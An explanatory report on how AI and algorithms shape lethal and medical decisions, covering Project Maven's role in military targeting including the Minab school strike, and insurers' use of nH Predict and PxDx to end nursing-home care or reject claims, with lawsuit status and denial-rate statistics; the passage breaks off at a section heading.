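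People also made fatal mistakes of their own in the later period. On 1 April 2018, a US drone strike killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, in a pickup truck. A task force watching live video of everyone who got into the truck had mistaken the mother and child for an adult man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes a military inquiry that found some of the staff were confused and inexperienced. Better image recognition might have helped them.

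Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and writes that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its supporters claim. That is a fair reading of the Somalia data, but the data don't rule out a benefit. Maven could have prevented some deaths even as looser rules raised the total. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but the Somalia figures don't support that claim either.

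### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the administration's count, 11,000 in about a month. That is roughly 350 a day, a little below Israel's rate in the first five weeks in Gaza.

Michael Kurilla ran US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, until 2025. In Lyngaas's article for CNN, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, he recalls that how fast people could gather and analyse data used to limit the number of strikes in Afghanistan. Centcom then built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets a day.

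Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning strikes on about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target would have fallen from roughly 50–100 hours to 2.4 minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and the lower figure can't include all the intelligence work behind each target, but the comparison shows how little planning time the company thinks a target now needs.

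### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

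Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school on the first day of the war. Most counts of the dead fall between 150 and 170. The most detailed, the Minab prosecutor's count from April, lists 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead. CNN, citing Iranian state media, reports at least 168 children killed, but this is probably the same total with everyone counted as a child.

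The administration at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had found by early March that US forces were probably responsible.

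*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the later Pentagon inquiry. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the inquiry. They describe a series of smaller failures, any one of which someone might have caught.

The first was in the records, where the main US target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a separate system that wasn't linked to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in information, and its automated replacement is years late.

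The images were out of date too. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But the painted walls and football pitch were already visible in 2018, so either the officials used a slightly older image than reported, or the school was in the picture and nobody recognised it.

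Then the war plan left little time for checks. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and Centcom put the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target fitted the operation's aims, but with Maven much of this took minutes.

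Centcom had also lost most of the people who might have asked who was using the building. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because commanders had not included the teams in the planning. At ten minutes per target, ten people could review 1,000 targets in about two working days, while one person would need about four weeks. The officials do not know whether a review would have identified the school.

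Another possible safeguard was target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. It is still unclear whether Centcom vetted the Minab target.

The Pentagon has treated the inquiry as unfinished, although the officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress include provisions meant to force the findings' release.

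A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also said that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### How far was AI to blame?

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the people who collect intelligence and maintain target lists were to blame. Later evidence supports their account of where the error came from. The school's entry was wrong years before the war, and nobody has reported that a vision program mistook the school for a naval building. Even a perfect object detector would not have helped if nobody ran it on a new image.

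But these sources spoke in March, before the main inquiry had reached its conclusions. In September the officials involved in that inquiry said a second problem was that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing suggests its software was to blame.

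Both accounts could be true. Maven may have worked as its contract required while its users assumed that it did more. That would be a case of automation bias in which the software may never have checked for the problem. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that military users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Nobody has explained how Centcom staff came to their understanding of Maven.

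It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. Slower planners would have used the same database, and a Revolutionary Guard naval site might have been on a much shorter target list too. But planners with fewer targets would have had more time for each one, and without Maven they would have had no reason to assume that software was checking for them. Political leaders also chose the speed, as they did in Gaza, and Maven made it feasible.

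Several facts that would help settle this are not public, including whether Maven itself recommended the school or only carried it through the process, whether Claude summarised or ranked the school's file, and what the approving commander saw.

The Pentagon says publicly that people remain in charge. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, and a Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command. Nothing known about Minab contradicts this, but the Pentagon's position doesn't address the officials' criticism that the people who made the decision had little time and misplaced confidence in the software that organised their information.

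### Would better software have caught the mistake?

There is a good case that more AI would have saved the school. Albergotti argues that a computer can examine far more information than human analysts can, and that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The military already had software that checks satellite images for changes, but according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally requested this check only after noticing something odd. A reviewer with only an old image would have had little reason to request it.

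Running the comparison automatically for every target would remove that obstacle. Some targeting experts want software that also checks each site against public services such as Google Maps and sends any anomaly to a person. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

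Such a check could be useful even if it raised many false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are really schools or clinics, and the software catches 4 of them but also flags 5% of the valid targets. Staff would have to examine about 54 sites, which would take 27 hours at half an hour each. That is little work to avoid four strikes on schools or clinics, provided someone has the time to do it and the authority to remove a target from the list.

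The check would still depend on its data. It could miss a new school that isn't on any map, and an enemy could try to protect a base by listing it as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, sees a more basic problem. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a profession over two decades. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

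More reliable checks could also encourage commanders to strike more often. Albergotti thinks AI would probably have prevented the Minab strike, but warns that automation could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

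## How do insurers use algorithms to end or refuse care?

US health insurers use software to predict when a patient should be able to leave a nursing home, and to pick out medical bills they can refuse. A doctor working for the insurer formally approves the result, as a person does in military targeting. Reporters found that managers at UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, pressed staff to end care by the date the software predicted. They also found that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, rejected bills in batches without opening the patients' files. Both companies dispute these accounts. Patients have sued both, as well as a third insurer, Humana, but none of the three cases has reached trial.

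### Who decides whether an insurer pays?

An insurer can refuse to pay before treatment by denying prior authorization, during treatment by ending payment, or afterwards by rejecting the bill. Some refusals concern only paperwork, but many states require one of the insurer's own doctors, known as a medical director, to review a case before the insurer refuses it as not medically necessary. Regulators told ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise.

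Normally a nurse screens the claim before the medical director sees it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal can cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills without reviewing them. If software lowers that cost, an insurer can profitably refuse bills it would once have paid.

Insurers have reason to question the care patients receive after a hospital stay. Ross and Herman (2023) report in an investigation for the health news site STAT that for decades nursing homes earned more by keeping patients longer, and some billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need or never received. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. A Medicare Advantage insurer can stop paying earlier if it decides that the patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria.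 The patient can appeal to an outside reviewer and later to a judge, but in the meantime has to pay the nursing home, run up a debt or leave.

### What nH Predict calculates

nH Predict belongs to NaviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. NaviHealth manages nursing home care for UnitedHealth's own plans, for Humana's and for those of many smaller insurers. In 2023 this work potentially affected more than 15 million people, about half of everyone in Medicare Advantage. When MedCity News (2018) described the tool, it drew on 4 million patient records, which NaviHealth had been collecting since the mid-1990s. By 2023 the database covered 6 million patients.

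A case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers a series of questions, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and whether the patient can read and understand a newspaper. The program finds similar people in the database and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay should last and when it should end. One case manager showed Ross and Herman the file of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. Within minutes, the program estimated a 17-day stay for him.

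The prediction is an average, so sicker patients will tend to need longer than predicted, as in the nursing home example earlier. Past stays are also a poor measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay depends on family support, the layout of a patient's home and what the patient can afford. The data don't distinguish patients who went home early because they ran out of money from those who recovered quickly.

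The tool's predicted stays could also get shorter over time. NaviHealth says the database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If insurers ended some of those members' stays too early, the program may treat the cut-offs as normal recoveries and predict shorter stays for the next patients. Nobody outside the company can tell how large this effect is, because NaviHealth has not published any study of the tool's accuracy.

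Several former employees found nH Predict useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to how managers used it.

### How a prediction becomes a cut-off date

After the takeover, NaviHealth set case managers a target for keeping patients' stays close to the software's predictions. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that stays could differ from the predictions by 3% in 2022 and by less than 1% in 2023. The company applied the target to the total for a group of patients, so if the software predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

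This leaves little room for anyone who recovers slowly. Ten patients with 17 days each would have 170 days in total, and as a group could exceed that by 1.7 days. If one of them needed ten more days of antibiotics through a drip, the other nine would have to leave a combined 8.3 days early to stay within the limit.

A case manager could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose the predictions are correct on average, but individual stays typically differ from a 17-day average by about 8 days. A case manager who had 100 patients and let each of them recover would exceed the 1% limit about four times in ten. They would need roughly 6,000 patients to reduce that to one time in 20. A 1% target is therefore a reasonable check on the software's average across a large company, but a poor measure of one employee's work.

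NaviHealth says it based the target on company-wide data, used several other measures of performance, and did not apply the target to the care of individual patients. However, the target appeared in a document listing a case manager's individual goals, and former case managers said supervisors watched their figures closely. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late.

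The predicted discharge date also determined when staff spoke to patients and reviewed their cases. One training document told case managers to mention the likely date at their first visit, so that a refusal would not surprise the patient, and to raise it again 24 to 48 hours before the refusal. Managers told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. If a nursing home said it was unsafe for a patient to leave, the case manager was to reply that the software had compared the patient with similar people, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

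A case manager could recommend more time, but one of NaviHealth's doctors made the final decision. In 2021 employees complained that these doctors were overruling them even when patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it was unaware of these complaints and trains its doctors to read all the documents in a case.

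Patients who won an appeal might get only a few more days of care. A former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. She said another refusal nearly always followed. According to NaviHealth, it may refuse care again because a wheelchair ramp the patient was waiting for has arrived, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

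### Does nH Predict decide who gets care?

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide that helps it tell families and nursing homes what care a patient may need. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors make all adverse coverage decisions and base them on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal".

This could be true of the final signature even if the prediction strongly influenced the outcome. The software's date determined when staff prepared a case for refusal, and the target discouraged them from arguing for an extension. By the time a doctor saw the file, the case manager might already have recommended ending payment.

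There is also direct evidence, from one case, that a doctor used the prediction. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, entered a nursing home in 2019, and nH Predict predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth, and it stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the refusal, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained. Her notes showed that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her payment for more than three weeks of care.

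Walter's case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of NaviHealth, so it isn't evidence of what happened under the later targets. In August 2020, just after the purchase, nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam would need a 15-day stay for a broken leg, although her doctor had told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. UnitedHealth stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date. A judge later ordered full payment for her stay, which lasted nearly three months and cost almost $40,000. The two rulings establish that the insurers should have paid for these patients, but not that the software replaced a doctor's judgement across thousands of cases.

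### The case of Gene Lokken

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is a proposed class action, in which a few people ask to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The plaintiffs tell Lokken's story in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), but these allegations have not been tested at trial.

Lokken, who was 91 and lived in Wisconsin, fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. His health deteriorated, and he entered a nursing home as a hospice resident. After about a month he began to improve, and on 24 June his orthopaedic doctor allowed him to start physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July. Around 20 July it stopped paying and told him that more days in the nursing home were not medically necessary.

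His therapist's notes recorded "Paralysis/Weakness", and the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth did not review them before deciding. When he appealed, the company replied that he had no acute medical problem, could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene. His family kept appealing and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for the nursing home until he died there in July 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to end Lokken's coverage, but they give no predicted length of stay in their account of his care. The documented link between the software and the cut-off is therefore much weaker for Lokken than for Walter or Millam. It is also unclear how much of the family's bill UnitedHealth would have owed. If Medicare's usual limit of 100 days applied and Lokken had used about 20, UnitedHealth would have covered at most 80 more days, or roughly $32,000 to $37,000 of the total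 of about $150,000.

Other plaintiffs describe repeated refusals. Jackie Martin, who had broken his back, twice persuaded an outside reviewer to restore his coverage in May 2023. The complaint says that he didn't contest the next refusal because he expected another, and that he died four days after going home. But outside reviewers rejected several appeals by other plaintiffs.

### How PxDx rejects bills in bulk

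Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler than nH Predict. It checks whether the procedure on a bill matches the diagnosis, without making any prediction about the patient. A team led by Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. The program marks bills that don't match the list for refusal and sends them to a medical director.

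Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Muney confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the cases, but defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including some for unnecessary or even harmful care.

The rule can deny payment for a test that the patient's records would justify. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

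According to internal documents reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One click could refuse dozens of claims, so the average doesn't show how long a doctor looked at each one.

The figure of 1.2 seconds per case is a little uncertain. ProPublica's web page had a live counter of the claims Cigna could have refused while the reader was on the page. In the North Dakota Legislature's (2025) copy of the page, the counter shows 6,618 claims after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds. That is 1.2 claims per second, or about 0.8 seconds per claim, so someone may have inverted the ratio. ProPublica repeated the figure of 1.2 seconds per case in a later article and attributed it to internal spreadsheets.

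One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, at one minute per claim. On this evidence, the doctors approved refusals without really reviewing the claims.

### Did PxDx speed up payment or create refusals?

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, because the system can approve a claim automatically if the diagnosis codes are correct. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It added that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care.

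The last point is correct but limited, and it marks an important difference from nH Predict. A PxDx refusal leaves a patient with a bill, usually for a few hundred dollars, while an nH Predict cut-off can leave someone who cannot walk with nowhere to recover. The point about speed is also plausible for bills that match the list, but it is unclear how many claims PxDx approves.

But speed cannot explain at least one of Cigna's decisions. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. An internal presentation said Cigna was then paying for the test in all cases without review, so adding it could hardly have made payment faster. Cigna added the test, expecting to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save about $2.4 million.

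Those estimates work out at about $135 per refusal. If a conventional review costs a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by having a nurse and a doctor examine each claim, but signing off refusals in bulk made them profitable. Another ProPublica document shows that Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal, so it would rarely have to pay for the fuller review it had skipped.

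### Where the lawsuits stand

The Lokken plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors while knowing the tool had a 90% error rate. They base that figure on refusals overturned on appeal. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict took the place of doctors.

On 13 February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims, including one for unjust enrichment, because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. Claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), a summary of a later order, explains that these claims can cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out the plan's terms. The plaintiffs say their agreements promised that UnitedHealth's clinical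 staff and physicians would make care decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on what Medicare should cover.

The main issue in the case is therefore who made the decisions, which is narrower than much of the public argument about it. In principle, UnitedHealth could win even if many refusals were medically wrong, provided that its clinicians really made them.

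On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). The judge granted in full the plaintiffs' requests about how UnitedHealth developed, used and oversaw the tool, including whether the company designed it "to supplant physician decision-making". The plaintiffs also won access to some material on staff training and government investigations. But the judge refused their requests about the tool's financial benefits and about incentives for NaviHealth employees to use it. That could be a serious loss, because the reported targets are the clearest explanation of how a prediction became a cut-off date. The order makes no finding on whether the allegations are true.

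The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans, because a plan that let software make the decisions was worth less than the one UnitedHealth had promised. On 10 August 2026, UnitedHealth asked in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence called the filed rate doctrine, which bars people from claiming damages by challenging rates that a government regulator has approved. A week later, the plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier and that UnitedHealth had known of their theory since 2023. The dispute could greatly affect the size of the case, since an overpayment claim might cover every member, including those who were never refused care.

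Nobody had given a deposition when UnitedHealth filed its motion. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to approve the class, and requires the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Six of the eight patients in the amended complaint have died, three of them since the plaintiffs filed it.

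On 30 October 2026, plaintiffs suing Cigna asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). They allege that Cigna unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims, and argue that a class action is the only realistic way to deal with so many claims.

Humana was still defending its own suit over nH Predict in October 2026, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Humana says it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve requests, and that only physician medical directors deny them. Susan Hagood was 80 when Humana stopped paying for her nursing home after two weeks. Her family told Ross and Herman that she was still incapacitated at the time. They joined the class action after an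 administrative law judge rejected their appeal.

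## How many denials are wrong, and is the algorithm to blame?

Patients' lawyers say nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but their figure covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Government auditors who sampled all kinds of denials from 2019 found that about 13% were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. UnitedHealth's denials of post-acute care rose steeply while it automated its reviews. But one rival was already denying about as large a share before it started using its own predictive tools, so company policy probably matters at least as much as software.

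### What the 90% figure measures

According to BenefitsPRO (2023), the reversals behind the 90% figure came from federal administrative law judges, whom patients reach only after losing two earlier appeals. The patients suing UnitedHealth also allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that the company relies on this.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials and both of the complaint's figures are right. Two patients appeal, and both probably win. The other 998 denials could all be correct or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

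The 0.2% is also much too low for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage. Healthcare Dive traces it to an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organization, of denials in 2021. But KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 7.5% of denied requests in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the rest, or about 380,000.

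KFF has since analysed figures for 2025 that insurers had to publish themselves. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that 14 companies denied 12% of standard Medicare Advantage requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures come from a different set of companies and requests, so they don't show that denials rose.

The best figures on post-acute care come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), who examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. According to its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a nursing home. They denied more than half of the requests for more expensive care in rehabilitation hospitals, which provide intensive therapy, and long-term hospitals, which treat people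 with several serious conditions. The table below applies the appeal and reversal rates from KFF's summary, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), to 1,000 denials of each kind.

| Kind of denial | Appeals per 1,000 denials | Reversals | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint's figures for nH Predict | 2 | about 2 | 0.2% | nearly 100% |
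| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 9% | 98% |
| Nursing homes, June 2024 | 180 | 171 | 17% | 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 310 | 133 | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term hospitals, June 2024 | 360 | 130 | 13% | 77% |

The lowest rate is right only if every denial nobody appealed was correct, and the highest only if all of them were wrong. Both rates also count every reversal as a mistake by the insurer, which it may not be. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. An insurer may also give in to protect its plan's public star rating, because any appeal it rejects goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the rating.

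Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing home denials that patients appealed. The company may have done so partly for tactical reasons, but that would also reflect badly on it. If nearly everyone who appeals wins, whether patients get care depends heavily on whether they or their families can appeal.

### What auditors found in a random sample

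Sampling from all denials, including those that nobody appealed, avoids this problem. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with 247 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts compared each request with Medicare's rules. If the case depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and three doctors had to agree before the auditors counted the care as necessary.

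The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules (8.9% to 19.3%, allowing for the margin of error). At that rate, the 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests in a year. The insurers had corrected only about a fifth of the wrong denials within three months, so appeals did not fix most of them.

On this evidence, the true error rate is much closer to the bottom of the table's ranges than to the top. But the audit covered every kind of care, and post-acute care was one of the areas where wrong denials were most prominent. The sample also dates from before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, and since 2024 the government has restricted insurers' use of criteria stricter than traditional Medicare's. The rate for nH Predict cases today could therefore be higher or lower than 13%.

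Many of the wrong denials came from insurers' own written rules. One insurer refused to pay for a $112 walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome. Its rules counted canes and walkers as similar devices and allowed one every five years, and the patient had received a cane within that time. The auditors' doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. An insurer can make this mistake without AI, although a computer could apply the same rule to many more patients.

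Software errors showed up more clearly in a separate sample of denied bills, 18% of which the insurers should have paid. One insurer's program picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be out of network. The insurer told the auditors that the same fault might have affected 163 other bills. Human reviewers also made mistakes. One denied payment for a cancer patient's radiation treatment after overlooking the authorization in the file.

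### Did denials rise because of automation?

The strongest evidence against the software comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its denial rate for all care barely changed.

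The table shows the share of requests that each insurer denied. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the subcommittee's figures for each type of facility.

| | UnitedHealthcare, 2019 | 2022 | Humana, 2019 | 2022 | CVS, 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | 1.4% | 12.6% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 71.4% | 55.4% | 51.3% | 39.3% | 48.1% |
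| Long-term hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| All three | 8.7% | 22.7% | 20.7% | 24.6% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

The timing of the rise in denials is consistent with automation being a cause. UnitedHealthcare announced in March 2021 that it was moving post-acute care to NaviHealth, and its denial rate for nursing homes rose from 4.1% in 2020 to 12.6% in 2022. It was also testing other software, including a model that approved some requests automatically and passed the rest to staff. According to minutes from April 2021, the model had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. A company committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

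UnitedHealthcare's staff explained the result by saying that the reviews using the model found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the extra denials were correct and the earlier reviews had been too lenient. The company's minutes are the only public evidence for this explanation, and the subcommittee did not audit the denials.

Comparison with the other insurers weakens the case against the software. Humana had used NaviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, yet its denial rate for nursing homes was low and fell slightly. Its combined rate rose mostly because it received fewer requests for nursing homes and more for rehabilitation hospitals, which it denied far more often. CVS was already denying 18.8% of nursing home requests in 2019, before it deployed AI to reduce spending on nursing home stays. UnitedHealthcare's combined rate started far below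 its rivals' and ended close to theirs, although by 2022 it denied a larger share of requests for both kinds of hospital than either rival did.

Other things changed in those years too. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing homes nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, before the move to NaviHealth. The government relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023 because of the pandemic, and some insurers suspended prior authorization in places, so 2020 is a poor baseline. This affects the subcommittee's finding about Humana, whose denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022 after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals. The 2022 rate was only four percentage points above the 2019 rate, so much of the rise may have been a return to normal. The pandemic is a less convincing explanation for UnitedHealthcare's increase, because its denials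 rose while the rules were looser.

These figures are also hard to use against nH Predict because they concern admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about when the insurer stopped paying for a stay. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described NaviHealth staff using nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that if this implied that the algorithm decided admissions, the presentation was wrong.

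### Do insurers without the software deny less?

The inspector general's 2026 figures allow a more direct comparison for nursing homes. NaviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of those, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors 9%. If NaviHealth had matched the 11%, it would have issued about one-fifth fewer denials. Insurers reversed 97% of the NaviHealth denials that patients appealed.

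That gap is real, but it may not be due to nH Predict. Other reviewers may use predictive software of their own, and NaviHealth may have received different kinds of request. The mix could matter a lot, because reviewers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. Denial rates also varied much more among individual insurers, from 0.4% to 23%, than between NaviHealth and the rest. For the two kinds of hospital, the three largest insurers all had higher denial rates than the average of their smaller competitors, according to MedCity News (2026). For rehabilitation hospitals, the rates were 66% at UnitedHealth, 54% at Humana and 51% at CVS, compared with 41% at the smaller insurers.

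Denial rates for all care are a poor guide to which insurer is strictest. UnitedHealth had the highest rate in KFF's 2024 data, at 12.8%, and Elevance the lowest, at 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received one approval request per member, while Elevance received three, so both companies denied about 13 requests per 100 members, as did Humana. An insurer that requires approval only when care is doubtful will deny a larger share of requests without necessarily denying more care.

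Insurers say that their programs can only approve requests, and that a person decides the rest. CVS's documents suggest that such a program can still affect denials, because someone has to choose how readily it approves. In 2019 CVS tested a model on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests at two settings. The stricter setting saved $3.6 million, while the looser one lost more than $400,000 because it approved more requests that staff would have denied. These "mistakes" made up 1.5% of requests at the stricter setting and 2.1% at the looser one.

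The software itself denies nothing, but the stricter setting sends more requests to people who may deny them. CVS began using the model in 2023, for nursing homes only. In 2022, the company had estimated that automatically approving inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs across all its insurance businesses, while denying such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs.

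### What do denials cost patients, and what do they save?

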